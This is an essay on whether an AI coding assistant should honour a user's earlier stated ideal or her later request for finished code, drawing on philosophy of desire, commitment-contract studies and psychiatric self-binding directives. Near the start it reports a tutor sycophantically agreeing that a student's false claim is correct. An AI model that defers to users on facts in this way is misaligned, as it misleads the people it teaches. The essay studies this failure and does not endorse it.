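*Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (2026) points out that the tutor knows the answer, and that the student can see this, gets frustrated and asks for the answer directly. The paper argues that written instructions are necessary but not enough, because a single prompt has to make the tutor warm, accurate and unwilling to reveal the solution at once. Developers therefore have to test the tutor against students who try to get the answer out of it. *Mitigating Scaffolding Collapse in Socratic Tutors via Representation Alignment* (2026) lists tactics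 such as demanding the answer, extracting it piece by piece and pretending to have understood.

Tutors can also defer to students about whether an answer is right. In an example from *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026), a student claims that a minimum wage never causes unemployment and asks whether the tutor is calling their notes wrong. The tutor replies that if the notes say so, the claim is correct for that course. This is a worse failure than giving Maya her code, because no student would knowingly ask for a false answer.

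*Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) classified 92.0% of student behaviour on an unrestricted platform as answer-seeking, compared with 66.5% on platforms that constrained the assistant. The students and courses may also have differed, so the constraints might not explain the whole gap. Students also shifted from exploring to extracting answers around assessments.

But most of this research starts from a teacher's or developer's view of what students should do. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) comes closer to Maya's first message, because its simulated users ask for guidance without the answer, and a model scores well if it gives them that. The test as described doesn't have the same user later ask for the answer.

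### An experiment on the conflict itself

No published study appears to have recorded a real person's stated ideal and then observed what an assistant did when that person later asked for the opposite. Researchers could start without human participants by sending a model the same request, "just give me the code", and varying only the stored information about the user. Some conversations would have no stored information, while others would include an ambition to become a programmer, saved either as a memory or as a custom instruction. Some versions would label the ambition as a hope and others as an instruction. A version with an unrelated ambition, such as becoming a baker, would show whether any ambition has the same effect.

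If the model withheld the code 30% of the time when the ambition was stored and 20% when it wasn't, researchers would need about 290 conversations per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They should repeat the test with a pasted error message and no request, since a stored ideal may matter most when the user hasn't said what kind of help they want.

Researchers could score the replies on the scale in *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* (2026), which runs from 1 (telling the student the answer) to 5 (leaving the whole step to the student). A reply that reminded Maya of her goal and then gave her the code would score close to 1, although both companies' rules allow it. They would therefore need to record separately whether the reply mentioned her goal and whether it praised her for having one.

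Finding out which reply is better would require a study with real learners. They would write down their aims in their own words, then use an assistant normally for a few weeks so that researchers could see how closely their habits matched those aims. After that, whenever they asked for finished code, they would randomly get the code, the code with a reminder, or a hint. Researchers would ask them that evening and a month later which reply they would have preferred, and give them a similar bug to fix alone.

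Some learners should also be able to choose the kind of help each time. *The Paradox of Agency-Preserving AI* (2026), which examines a second AI that regulates how learners use the first, distinguishes authority over the task from authority over when and how strongly an AI steps in. A learner might resent a hint the software picked, even if they would have welcomed the same hint had they picked it themselves.

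## Which should count as the person's values, the ideal or the conduct?

A study like that might find that learners liked getting finished code at the time, but wished a month later that the assistant had given them a hint instead. The researchers would still have to decide which judgement to go by. Philosophers have argued since the 1970s about a general version of this problem, which is whether a person's values lie in what they wish would motivate them or in what actually does.

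### The case for the ideal

Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) describes three people addicted to the same drug, none of whom can resist it. The first hates the addiction and fights every craving. The second takes the drug without caring which of their desires they act on. The third is delighted to be addicted and would try to revive the craving if it faded. All three keep taking the drug, so an observer who went only by their conduct would conclude that they want the same thing.

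Frankfurt distinguishes the first addict by his second-order volition, a desire for a particular desire to be the one that leads to action. This addict wants to take the drug and also wants to refrain, and he wants the desire to refrain to guide what he does. By siding with that desire, he makes it "more truly his own" and withdraws from the other.

A person can have a second-order desire, wanting to feel a certain desire, without wanting to act on it. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel their craving to understand it, but doesn't want to take the drug. Some stated ideals may be like this. A person can enjoy the thought of being an opera lover without wanting to spend any evenings at the opera. If Maya's first message expresses a volition in Frankfurt's sense, she must already want to work things out at least a little, because otherwise she would have no such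 desire to side with. If she only likes the thought of being that kind of person, his argument gives her message no special authority.

David Lewis went further in *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), proposing that to value something is to desire to desire it. His example is an addict who desires the high but wishes he didn't, and who doesn't desire sobriety but wishes he did. Lewis concludes that the addict values sobriety. By the same definition, Maya already values craftsmanship if she wants to want it, regardless of what she types at midnight.

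Frankfurt's doctor is an awkward case for this definition because the doctor wants to want the drug but doesn't value it. Lewis could answer that the doctor wants the craving only as a means of helping patients. A more practical problem is that the definition would credit the students who overstated their gym visits with the same value as the students who went, provided that both groups wanted to want exercise. An assistant would still need to tell the two groups apart, and calling the ideal a value doesn't help it do that.

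Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) gives a different reason to take ideals seriously. Callard's aspirants are trying to acquire a value that they can't yet fully appreciate. Someone who takes a music class in the hope of coming to love classical music can't say exactly what is good about it, because learning to hear that is the point of the class. Callard calls these reasons "proleptic", meaning that they anticipate a better understanding than the person has now. Ambitious people, by contrast, pursue things such as money or status whose value they think they already grasp.

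If Maya is an aspirant, we should expect her to lapse, and her conduct after three weeks is a poor guide to what she values. But Callard's account gives more reason to be patient with an ideal than to endorse it. Some people who take the music class find nothing of value in classical music, though at first they may feel much the same as those who end up loving it. Aspiring in Callard's sense also takes work, such as going to the class, and a person who only types a goal into a settings page has barely started.

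### Is a higher-order desire just another desire?

Gary Watson objects in *Free Agency* (1975) that second-order volitions are themselves only desires. Adding them to a conflict increases "the number of contenders" without giving any of them authority over the rest. Maya wants the code, and she also wants her wish to learn to prevail. If the second desire outranks the first because it is about the first, a third desire about the second should outrank both, and so on without end. She could also be as indifferent to her second-order desires as Frankfurt's second addict is to his cravings.

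Frankfurt had anticipated the regress. He argued that once a person commits decisively to a desire, no higher-level question remains. Watson replies that such a commitment is arbitrary if it only means refusing to consider higher-level desires.

*Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* (Peeters, 2016) traces how Frankfurt's answer developed. In 1988 he compared the decision to checking a sum. A person could keep checking forever, but can reasonably stop once the results agree and there is no reason to expect a different one. In 1992 he added that people identify with a desire when they are satisfied with it, meaning that nothing in them is pushing for a change.

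The comparison with arithmetic explains why stopping needn't be arbitrary, but a sum has a right answer, and agreement between checks is evidence of it. If Maya's reflections keep agreeing that craftsmanship matters, their agreement would also need to be evidence of something, presumably that craftsmanship is worth her time. Her judgement of what is worthwhile would then determine what she values, which is close to Watson's own view. Satisfaction is an even weaker test, because after a year of finished code Maya might feel no urge to change anything, and on this account the code would be what she really wants.

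Frankfurt's later lectures, *Taking Ourselves Seriously; Getting It Right* (2005), leave even more room for counting conduct as part of a person's values. He still holds that merely having a desire gives a person no reason to act on it. A father who feels a sudden impulse to kill his beloved son has no reason to do it, not even a weak one that his love outweighs. He only has to decide whether to accept the desire as his own or shut it out. But people can accept a desire without approving of it, even "in weary resignation", and Frankfurt says we normally accept what we find in ourselves. Unless Maya actively resists her wish for the code, it belongs to her as much as her ambition does.

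Watson instead separates valuing from desiring. He defines people's values as the principles and ends that they would describe, when calm and not deceiving themselves, as making up a good, fulfilling and defensible life. He thinks that people usually start by asking what is most worth doing, and only rarely ask which of their desires they want to win. Their second-order volitions follow from their answer to the first question. If Maya judges that learning to debug is worth the evening, she will, as a result, want her desire to debug to win.

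Watson still defends reflection over impulse, but he thinks that never being inclined to act on a supposed value, even in suitable circumstances, counts against the claim that someone holds it. Maya would pass this weak test if she tried on one evening in ten. The requirement that she not deceive herself is much more demanding, and an assistant can't reliably check whether she meets it. Watson also concedes that it is "something of a fiction" that most people have a coherent conception of the good life.

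### When conduct is wiser than the ideal

Watson and Frankfurt start from cases such as addiction, in which the person's reflective view is plainly better than their conduct, while Nomy Arpaly starts from cases in which it is worse. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that this is wrong, because everyone has taught him that it is theft. He decides to turn Jim in but can't do it when he gets the chance, and he blames his own weakness. In *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), Arpaly argues that Huck deserves moral credit because his time with Jim has made him respond to Jim as a fellow human being, even though he can't put this into words and it contradicts his principles.

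Another of Arpaly's examples is closer to Maya's case. In an article from 2000, she describes Emily, who has always believed that she should get a doctorate in chemistry. Once she starts, Emily feels restless and sad and can't motivate herself to study. She sees these feelings as obstacles, but they are responses to features of the programme that make it wrong for her, such as research that doesn't use her main talents. Arpaly argues that it would be more rational for Emily to leave, against her own best judgement, than to stay. Maya's nightly requests for code might similarly be a sign that she would be happier designing products than debugging them.

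Arpaly holds that Emily's unhappiness counts because it responds to good reasons. She doesn't hold that conduct is always wiser than the ideal. A bad mood after a poor night's sleep, for example, might respond to nothing in particular. An assistant would have difficulty telling such a mood from unhappiness like Emily's, because both would lead to the same requests.

Other people can also instil an ideal that works against the person who holds it. Watson notes that someone may feel compelled, only because of their upbringing and against their own judgement, to stay near their family or to avoid divorce at all costs. He doesn't count such feelings as values. But a person who says "divorce is wicked" out of habit uses the same words as one who believes it on reflection. A gay man from a hostile community might sincerely wish that he weren't attracted to men, and a system that helped him live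 up to this ideal would be taking the community's side.

Illness can have a similar effect. Some people with anorexia wish they didn't want food, and feel they have failed when they eat. A theory that always gave priority to the higher-order wish would count eating as a lapse. Frankfurt could answer that he is explaining which desires are a person's own, not which are good for them. That is a fair defence, but it means a developer can't rely on the theory alone to decide what an assistant should encourage.

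Hostile surroundings can distort conduct just as easily. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, cite Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum's argument that people's preferences adapt to what is available to them. Someone who never had the chance to study may show no interest in studying, and their ideal may be the only evidence of what they would have chosen.

The table applies these views to four explanations of Maya's request for the code.

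| Why Maya asks for the code | Frankfurt | Watson | Arpaly |
|---|---|---|---|
| She is tired, and annoyed with herself for giving in | The ideal | The ideal | The ideal, unless she has good reason to stop for the night |
| She has calmly decided that this bug isn't worth her evening | The request | The request | The request, if she is right about the bug |
| She has made peace with asking, but still thinks that learning would be better | The request, because she accepts it | The ideal, because she judges it better | Depends on which responds to better reasons |
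| She mostly dislikes programming, but thinks she ought to love it | The ideal, if she wants it to govern what she does | The ideal, if the judgement is her own | The request, if her dislike responds to something real |

All three agree on the second row and nearly agree on the first. In both rows, the answer depends mainly on why she asked, and very little on the fact that one message is an ideal and the other a request. A mistake would harm her most in the last row, because an assistant that sided with the ideal could help her spend years on work she dislikes.

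Maya may also not need to choose between her ideal and her conduct. *It's Easy Being Free*, a paper on theories of this kind, points out that a person whose ideal and conduct conflict can revise the ideal to fit the conduct, and that this may be the more rational choice. In *In Defense of Ambivalence*, Feldman and Hazlett reject Frankfurt's view that people should aim to be wholehearted, and argue that being torn sometimes contributes to a person's wellbeing. If Maya kept wanting to get some sleep, she might take a little longer to learn debugging but enjoy it more.

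### How do outsiders decide which is the real person?

George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe studied how people decide what someone else really wants in *Value Judgments and the True Self* (2014). Participants read short descriptions of people and judged how far various behaviours reflected each person's true self, meaning who the person was deep down. They were more likely to see the true self in behaviour they considered morally good than in behaviour they considered bad.

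Participants who disagreed about what was good also disagreed about the true self. When a character's behaviour changed in a way that liberals tend to approve of, liberal participants were more likely than conservatives to say that the character's true self had emerged. Conservatives were more likely to say this when the change was one that conservatives tend to approve of.

A further experiment compared behaviour that came from a person's beliefs with behaviour that came from their feelings. Observers should have favoured considered beliefs if they generally shared Frankfurt's or Watson's view, and feelings if they shared a romantic view of human nature. But in both cases they tended to see the true self in whatever they approved of. A later paper, *Consistent Belief in a Good True Self in Misanthropes and Three Interdependent Cultures* (2018), found the same optimism even among people with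 a low opinion of humanity.

Despite these results, any particular judgement about a true self could still be right, since people may well be good deep down. But a liberal and a conservative who reach opposite conclusions about the same person can't both be right, and each will feel they have discovered something about that person. An annotator who thinks that the real Maya wants to learn may have the same feeling.

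People also act on such judgements. In *What Motivates Paternalism?* (2021), the economists Sandro Ambuehl, Douglas Bernheim and Axel Ockenfels had some participants decide which options others would have when choosing between less money sooner and more money later. These participants often removed the impatient options, although they could have given advice instead, and they believed that removing them made the choosers better off.

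Participants removed impatient options even when every payment lay in the future and nobody faced the temptation of immediate cash. This suggests that they weren't only trying to protect others from temptations they wish they could resist themselves. Ambuehl and colleagues conclude that participants acted as if they wanted others to choose in line with the participants' own aspirations, a pattern the paper calls ideals-projective paternalism. Someone who aspires to be patient but often isn't could therefore still impose patience on a stranger. Participants' choices in the experiment also predicted their support for real paternalistic policies.

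### The risk for people who write an AI's values

Users want to become many things, but a developer who writes "help users become who they want to be" probably pictures someone who wants to learn, exercise or spend less time online, even if the developer sincerely means to defer to users. In its 2025 rules, OpenAI went further and told the assistant to assume that users have a weak preference for self-actualization. The people who write such rules are often ambitious and highly educated, so they may readily believe that everyone's better self is ambitious and highly educated too.

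Reviewing examples like Maya's won't reveal the problem, because the developer's values agree with the user's ideal. Reversing the example helps. Suppose one user wishes they spent more time with their family but keeps working late, and another wishes they worked harder but keeps leaving early to see their family. The table shows which side three kinds of reviewer would take.

| User's ideal | User's conduct | Reviewer who trusts ideals | Reviewer who trusts conduct | Reviewer who admires family life |
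|---|---|---|---|---|
| More time with family | Works late | Family | Work | Family |
| More time at work | Leaves early for family | Work | Family | Family |

The reviewer who trusts ideals and the one who admires family life give the same answer in the first row and different answers in the second, so a developer who used only the first example couldn't tell them apart. A company could build many such pairs and give them to the people who write its rules, to its annotators, and to the model. If the model defends the ideal in one example of each pair and the conduct in the other, it has learned what its developers approve of, regardless of its written rules on respecting users' goals.

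Passing this test wouldn't make a rule right. A model that defended every ideal would pass, but it would also help a person with anorexia eat less. Some outside judgement about what is good for people is hard to avoid. But the developer would have to defend it as a judgement about health, and couldn't present it as what the user really wants.

### What we would want if we were better

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) is the most ambitious proposal to build ideals into an AI. A future superintelligent AI would work out what humanity would want if we knew more, thought faster and "were more the people we wished we were", and would act where those wishes agree.

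The first condition is fairly easy to accept. If someone wants a diamond and picks box A because they wrongly believe the diamond is in it, a helper who knows it is in box B should hand them box B. Extrapolation here corrects a factual mistake. Becoming more like the person one wishes to be, however, changes the desires themselves and moves them toward the ideal.

The result may depend on the order of the steps. If Maya first learned more about programming, she might find that many programmers have AI write most of their code, and lose interest in debugging on her own. If she first became the person she wished she were, she might love debugging too much to care what other programmers do. Yudkowsky answers that the AI should extrapolate "as we wish that extrapolated". But this appeals to another wish, about how to treat our wishes, and Watson's question of why one wish should have the final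 say applies to it too.

Yudkowsky wanted the AI to hold back where people's extrapolated wishes conflict or are hard to predict, a sensible precaution against imposing one group's values on everyone. But requiring agreement adds another difficulty, because people agree on admirable ideals much more readily than on what to give up for them, as the public consultations on AI rules suggest. If extrapolation doesn't fully resolve those trade-offs, the wishes left for the AI to act on could be the ones that everyone professes and few people live by. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make the more basic objection that it is "far from clear how to operationalize" principles of this kind.

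### Replacing preferences with the ideal of a good assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the premise that an AI serving one person should aim to satisfy that person's preferences. They argue that people construct preferences from their values and reasons, so preferences are only evidence of what matters to someone. When preferences change because a person has learned something, an AI can aim at the better-informed version. But when someone drifts, decides to live differently or adapts to an addictive environment, the new preferences are no better informed than the old ones, and there may be no neutral way to choose between them.

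One suggestion is to treat a person as a series of selves at different times and add up what each wants. If every message counted equally, Maya's one statement of her ideal would be outweighed by her 20 requests for code. If reflective moments counted more, someone would have to decide how much more. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that this approach ignores the unity of a life, since Maya is one person who has to live with both the ideal and the requests.

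Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning an assistant with the normative ideal of a good assistant, a set of standards for the role that everyone affected has negotiated and agreed on. Such an assistant admits its uncertainty about what the person wants. When a choice is hard, it helps the person make an informed decision without claiming to know which option is best. It recognises that people's values can take priority over their immediate requests, and it lets those values change without manipulating them. Preference-based training already works partly this way, they point out, because annotators usually judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless, not whether they want it for themselves.

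However, the ideal of a good assistant doesn't decide Maya's case. Putting values ahead of requests favours giving her a hint, while respecting her autonomy favours giving her the code. People would have to choose between these when they negotiated the standards. The experiments on paternalism suggest that many of them, asked what a good assistant would do for a learner, might describe what they aspire to themselves. Negotiation would at least expose their disagreements, but it wouldn't correct an aspiration that nearly everyone shared and few would want enforced.

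### Authenticity and the feed

The same dispute applies to recommender systems, which choose what people see online. Brown (2026) argues in *Recommended Selves* that these systems can help or hinder people's authenticity. One part of authenticity is volitional alignment, or acting on the desires one reflectively endorses. Following Frankfurt, Brown holds that second-order desires make up who we really are, even when we fail to act on them.

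Feeds do badly by this standard because they learn from behaviour that is weak evidence of what people endorse. Suppose someone stays on a video for 12 seconds. They may have enjoyed it, thought it a waste of time, or watched because they hated it. They may not have been watching, because their spouse had started talking. The system records the same 12 seconds in every case. Brown recommends asking users what they want to see, through surveys or conversation.

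The other part of authenticity is self-understanding, and Brown's examples of it favour behaviour. The BBC journalist Ellie House realised that she was bisexual after Netflix and Spotify kept recommending series and playlists with lesbian and bisexual themes. If the services had shown her only what she asked for, she might have found out later or not at all. Brown acknowledges this tension between control and discovery, and proposes telling users about the patterns the system has found and asking whether they want more of the same.

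An explanation matters because people can also draw the wrong conclusion from a feed. Brown imagines Farah, who considers herself a progressive Muslim but keeps seeing posts aimed at conservative Muslim women because of the neighbourhood she lives in. She concludes that she must be behaving like a conservative and distances herself from her relatives. A coding assistant that told Maya "you seem to prefer finished code" could mislead her in the same way.

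Brown's account is most vulnerable in its main example, a lawyer who chose the career to please her parents and "deep down" wants to paint. Most readers will agree that she is really a painter. But many would say the same of a woman who paints every day and wishes she were a lawyer because her parents taught her to admire lawyers, even though her second-order desire favours the law. Brown could reply that this woman lacks self-understanding, since her wish isn't truly her own. That may be right, but then second-order desires don't decide who she is without a further judgement about which of them are authentic. Newman and colleagues' participants made that kind of judgement according to their own values.

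### Can an assistant make the two agree?

Another option is to stop choosing between ideal and conduct and try to reduce the conflict. *Constructive Alignment* treats a person's preferences as having four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and abstract values. It assumes that AI systems will inevitably change these layers, and tries to set limits on how. Besides the test of reflective endorsement, it proposes a limit on inner conflict. Call the disagreement between the layers $D_0$ at the start, $D_1$ one step later, and so on up to $D_T$ at the end. The total conflict is

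$$D_0+\gamma D_1+\gamma^2 D_2+\dots+\gamma^T D_T.$$

Setting $\gamma$ below 1 makes later conflict count for less. An acceptable system keeps the total within a set tolerance.

Suppose Maya's conflict score is 1 for each evening she wants to learn but takes the code, and 0 for each evening after the conflict ends, with $\gamma=1$. If an assistant always hands over the code without comment, her total after 30 evenings is 30. If it gradually gets her to enjoy debugging and succeeds after ten evenings, the total is 10. If it tells her that learning to debug is pointless now that AI writes code, and she gives up her ambition after three evenings, the total is 3. The third total is the lowest because abandoning an ideal is often the quickest way to end its conflict with conduct.

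The paper has other constraints that might stop the third assistant. One forbids making people's factual beliefs less accurate, but it wouldn't apply if what the assistant told Maya were a matter of opinion. Another is that a system should keep a person's options open when their preferences are uncertain or in conflict. This favours the second assistant, since Maya has more options if she can debug, but the paper gives no formula for weighing this against the other constraints.

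A further constraint limits how much, and how quickly, a system may change someone's preferences compared with a baseline. The paper suggests that in education the baseline might be a human tutor. A tutor would probably have kept Maya debugging, so the third assistant would have moved her far from the baseline and the second hardly at all. If the baseline were a busy colleague who hands over working code and sees little value in debugging, the reverse would be true.

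The choice of baseline therefore largely determines the answer. The paper concedes that a baseline of no intervention would be wrong for someone whose preferences already reflect addiction or discrimination, and that its framework can't determine which changes in a person are improvements without further value judgements. It calls for developers to state those judgements openly so that others can dispute them.

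## When should an earlier statement bind a later choice?

Maya could take some of these judgements out of the developer's hands by deciding in advance what the assistant should do when her ideal and her conduct conflict. Someone who says "I value exercise" is telling people what they care about, without asking anyone to hold them to it. Someone who tells a friend "If I'm not at the gym by seven on Monday, come and get me" is asking the friend to step in even if they would rather stay in bed that morning. A person can sincerely say the first without wanting the second, just as most people who value honesty wouldn't agree to wear a lie detector.

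Economists and philosophers call this kind of self-binding precommitment. Their standard example is Ulysses, who wanted to hear the Sirens, whose song lured sailors to their deaths. He had his crew plug their ears with wax, tie him to the mast, and ignore him if he begged them to let him go. Verbeek (2007) sets out a definition by the philosopher Jon Elster, in which people commit themselves by acting now so that they have fewer options later. If $A$ is the set of options Maya would otherwise have at midnight and $A'$ is the set she has after binding herself, then

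$$A' \subsetneq A,$$

which means that $A'$ contains nothing new and lacks at least one option in $A$. Typing an ideal into a settings page removes nothing from the set. A weaker kind of commitment keeps every option available but attaches a penalty to some of them.

Pelc (2026), in *Ulysses Unbound*, asks how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust, the one who gave the order or the one struggling against the ropes. This is fairly easy to answer because Ulysses was thinking clearly when he gave the order, and he said when it would apply and what the crew should do. The order also ended once the ship was past the Sirens.

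A valid request to be bound needs all four of these features. Unless the person names the situation and the response, the helper has to guess when to step in and how far to go. A request made when the person wasn't competent has no better claim to be followed than the later one that contradicts it. Without a way out, the person could be stuck with a mistake permanently.

### What happens when people bind themselves?

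Some people accept such restrictions even when they get nothing extra in return. In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin surveyed 1,777 current and former clients of a bank in the Philippines, then offered 710 of them, chosen at random, a savings account that stayed locked until the client reached a date or an amount they had picked. Of the 710, 202 (28%) opened an account. A year later, average savings had grown by 81 percentage points more among people who received the offer than in the control group. According to Innovations for Poverty Action, only about half of those who opened an account had deposited money in it by then, so roughly 100 people probably account for most of the increase.

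In *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) tested a harsher commitment. Smokers could deposit money for six months and then take a urine test for nicotine. They got the money back if they passed, and otherwise it went to charity. Only 11% of the smokers offered this contract accepted, but the whole group offered it was 3 percentage points more likely than the control group to pass the test. The difference persisted in surprise tests at 12 months.

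If the offer had no effect on smokers who declined it, the contract raised the chance of quitting by about 27 percentage points ($3/0.11$) among those who signed. J-PAL's *CARES Commitment Savings for Smoking Cessation in the Philippines* reports that 66% of signers failed to quit. So out of every 100 signers, about 27 quit because of the contract, 7 would have quit anyway, and 66 lost their deposits. J-PAL adds that frequent visits from deposit collectors may explain some of the benefit. Giné and colleagues disclose that Karlan was president of stickK.com, which offers commitment contracts online.

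Limits on phone use are closer to what an assistant could offer. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) gave a randomly chosen group of people an app that let them set a daily time limit for each of their other apps. A new limit took effect the next day, so people set it before they faced the temptation. Some could "snooze" a limit to get more time, in most cases after waiting two to 20 minutes, while others couldn't snooze at all. The experiment had 1,933 participants, according to The Hamilton Project's *Digital addiction* (2026).

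People with access to the limits used their phones substantially less, and the researchers used an economic model to attribute 31% of social media use to self-control problems. They also found that people are only partly aware of these problems. Those who would benefit most from a limit may therefore not think to ask for one.

### The gym members who committed to both

*Who Chooses Commitment?* (Carrera, Royer and colleagues, 2019) found a serious problem with treating a commitment as a person's true preference, which the results above might seem to support because committing is harder than stating an ideal. The researchers offered 1,248 gym members a choice between $80 with no conditions and $80 only if they went to the gym at least 12 times in the next four weeks. The second option can never pay more than the first, so the main reason to choose it is to push oneself to go. Nearly half (49%)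 chose it. When the target was eight visits, 64% did, and when it was 16, 32% did.

The contracts changed behaviour. Members randomly assigned to the 12-visit condition went to the gym 3.51 more times on average. But Carrera and colleagues also offered members $80 if they went *fewer* than 8, 12 or 16 times. Hardly anyone needs a contract to go to the gym less, yet between 27% and 34% of members took these contracts, and about half of the people who committed to going more also committed to going less.

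Nobody can be using both contracts for self-control. Carrera and colleagues checked whether members had confused the two or stopped paying attention, and concluded that neither explained the result. They think many people misjudged what the contracts were worth, perhaps because they tend to accept any new option they are offered.

Overconfidence seems to have contributed too, since a member who feels certain of reaching 12 visits expects the contract to cost nothing. When the researchers showed members their past attendance and told them that people at this gym tended to overestimate their future visits, fewer chose the contracts to go more often.

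A rough calculation shows how expensive it can be. On average, members valued getting their future selves to the gym at $1.78 per extra visit, so 3.51 extra visits are worth about $6.25. If $q$ is the chance that a member misses the target even with the contract in force, the contract costs $80q$ dollars on average. It is worth taking only if

$$80q < 6.25, \qquad \text{or} \qquad q < 0.08.$$

Few people can be 92% sure of going to the gym three times a week for a month. Using a much more detailed model, Carrera and colleagues estimate that the people who chose the 12-visit contract lost the equivalent of $18.69 each. They caution that other contracts, or contracts for other behaviours, might do better.

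An assistant that asked Maya "shall I hold you to this?" would therefore learn little from a yes. It could learn more by also offering the reverse, giving her finished code on evenings when she asks for hints. If she agreed to both, she'd be like the gym members who took both contracts. It could also offer her a week's trial and then ask again. Carrera and colleagues cite a study by Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan in which the data-entry workers who chose commitments were the ones who showed signs of needing them, but only after they had some experience with the contracts.

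### Consenting in advance to treatment

Psychiatry has the most developed rules for such requests. In a self-binding directive, a person who is well consents to hospital admission and treatment during a future episode of illness, even if they refuse when the episode comes. People with bipolar disorder are obvious candidates because their episodes tend to recur and they often refuse help while ill.

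Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, asked 932 people in the UK diagnosed with bipolar disorder whether such a statement was a good idea, and 719 (77%) said it definitely or probably was. The researchers analysed the reasons that 565 of them gave in their own words. Of the 463 in that group who supported the idea, 411 (89%) said illness distorts their thinking. One wrote, "It is my well views and opinions that should be acted upon."

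Of the 65 who rejected the idea, 26 said their thinking when unwell could still be valid. One person described being happy and productive when manic and didn't want a psychiatrist to take that away. Another claimed "the right to make decisions even if they are bad ones".

Gergel and colleagues surveyed people on a charity mailing list, and only 5.6% of those on the list completed the survey. The question began "Some people think a 'self-binding statement' is a good idea", which may have encouraged people to agree. But many respondents knew what they were agreeing to, since 62% had been in hospital for their mental health and 34% had been there against their will.

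The Netherlands has had legal provisions for these directives since 2008 and replaced them with a new law in 2020. *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (Scholten, Efkemann and colleagues, 2023) describes the current rules. The person must be at least 16 and write the directive with their mental health professional, and an independent physician must confirm that they are competent to do so. The directive must specify the circumstances in which it applies, the treatment to give, how long compulsory treatment can last and when it has to stop. These rules include the four features of Ulysses's order and add the physician's check of competence.

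Scholten and colleagues say that, even with a valid directive, it would be impermissible to override a refusal by someone who is competent when they refuse. Nauta and Meynen (2025) write in *Autonomy and compulsory care in the Netherlands* that under Dutch law a competent patient's wishes prevail unless the patient's life is in danger or they pose a serious risk to others. A directive mainly helps when the person has lost the ability to decide, and even then legal authorisation can take more than four weeks. In an interview study, Van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023) report that few people complete a directive and that doctors rarely provide compulsory care based on one.

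Directives can also work without force. Scholten and colleagues note that relatives and doctors can use a directive to remind a person what they decided when they were well, and persuade them to go to hospital voluntarily.

### Does the later self have an equal say?

Maya is tired at midnight, but she is as competent as she was when she wrote her first message, so it is unclear why that message should overrule what she wants now. In *Contract and the Problem of Fickle People*, Bagchi argues that people continually revise their values and plans, and that binding commitments favour the older ones over the newer ones. If Maya has learned something about programming in three weeks, she may be better informed when she writes her second message.

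Schelling (1982) warns in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command* that the people who discuss these questions aren't neutral. Almost everyone sides with the person who set the alarm clock against the one who won't get up. But Schelling points out that he writes only when he is awake, so the self that would prefer to stay in bed "goes unrepresented". Later gratitude doesn't settle the matter either. Someone who begged others to stop a painful operation may survive and thank them for continuing, but by then they no longer face the pain. Similarly, people who write articles about someone like Maya are seldom dealing with her bug themselves.

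Sebo (2014), in *The Just Soul*, makes the most radical version of the objection. He imagines a poet who likes early mornings and a punk musician who likes to stay out all night. A scientist makes them share one body, with the poet in charge by day and the musician by night. The poet still shouldn't drug the musician to get an early start. Sebo then has them share more and more of a mind, and argues that they owe each other fair terms even when they have become one person's day self and night self. But he also thinks they may restrain each other much more often than two friends may, because their lives are so closely connected.

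One reply is that an earlier statement can bind a later choice when the person's judgment has become impaired. *Is There an Ethical Dilemma in Xenotransplantation?*, a 2026 paper on animal-to-human transplants, says that binding is typically justified when a person expects a period in which they won't be able to decide well, and that this justification fails if no such period is coming. Standing and Lawlor, in *Ulysses Contracts in Psychiatric Care*, extend the reply by arguing that competence comes in degrees. A patient may be competent enough to refuse treatment and still be less competent than when they signed the contract. This is persuasive for people who have relapsed before and know how an episode develops. But if it applied to ordinary tiredness, it could be used to dismiss almost anything people say late at night.

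Franklin-Hall (2023) replies in *Binding the Self* that, whether or not the person is ill, an earlier request has authority over a later one only if it better expresses the values the person still has. If Maya still cares about becoming a programmer and only wants to go to bed, her first message might pass this test, but if she has decided to become a designer, it fails, however carefully she worded it. Somebody still has to judge which message fits her values better, which reopens the previous section's disputes about ideals and conduct.

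Another reply is that a person's other selves also have a stake. Wilkinson (2023), in *The harm principle, personal identity and identity-relative paternalism*, considers patients who refuse treatment and leave a future self to suffer for it. If that future self is enough like another person, the refusal looks more like harming someone else, which gives others a stronger reason to step in. By this argument, the Maya who has to fix a bug alone next year also has a claim. But Wilkinson is writing about serious harm, and one evening's finished code does her very little harm.

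People also keep promises they have come to regret, and courts enforce contracts on people who have changed their minds. But as Schelling explains, a promise needs a recipient, who can always release the person who made it. Someone who makes a promise to themselves can therefore cancel it at will. Maya addressed her message to an assistant, but the assistant loses nothing if she changes her mind, so only she has a claim to enforce it.

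### What could Maya's first message justify?

Maya's "make me work things out myself" does ask the assistant to act, and nothing suggests she wasn't competent when she wrote it. But she didn't say which situations she meant. She may have meant every bug, or only the ones she could learn from, and she probably wasn't thinking about work due in an hour. "Make me" could mean a hint, a question or a refusal. She also didn't say how long the arrangement should last, how she could end it, or what the assistant should do if she later asked for the code.

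| Response to "just give me the code" | Effect on her options | What it needs | Does her first message justify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance: the code, without comment | None | Her current request | It doesn't need to |
| Reminder: one mention of her goal, then the code | None | A goal that she hasn't withdrawn | Yes |
| Delay: a hint now, the code after a set time | She has to wait | Her agreement to a wait in this situation | No, but the assistant can offer one |
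| Firm refusal: no code tonight | She has to write it or get it elsewhere | All four conditions, and a strong reason to set aside what she wants now | No |

A reminder takes nothing away from her, so it needs the least support. It also fits the rule that a later instruction replaces an earlier one, because she still gets the code. If she has said she's in a hurry, or has answered the same reminder twice this week, the assistant should skip it.

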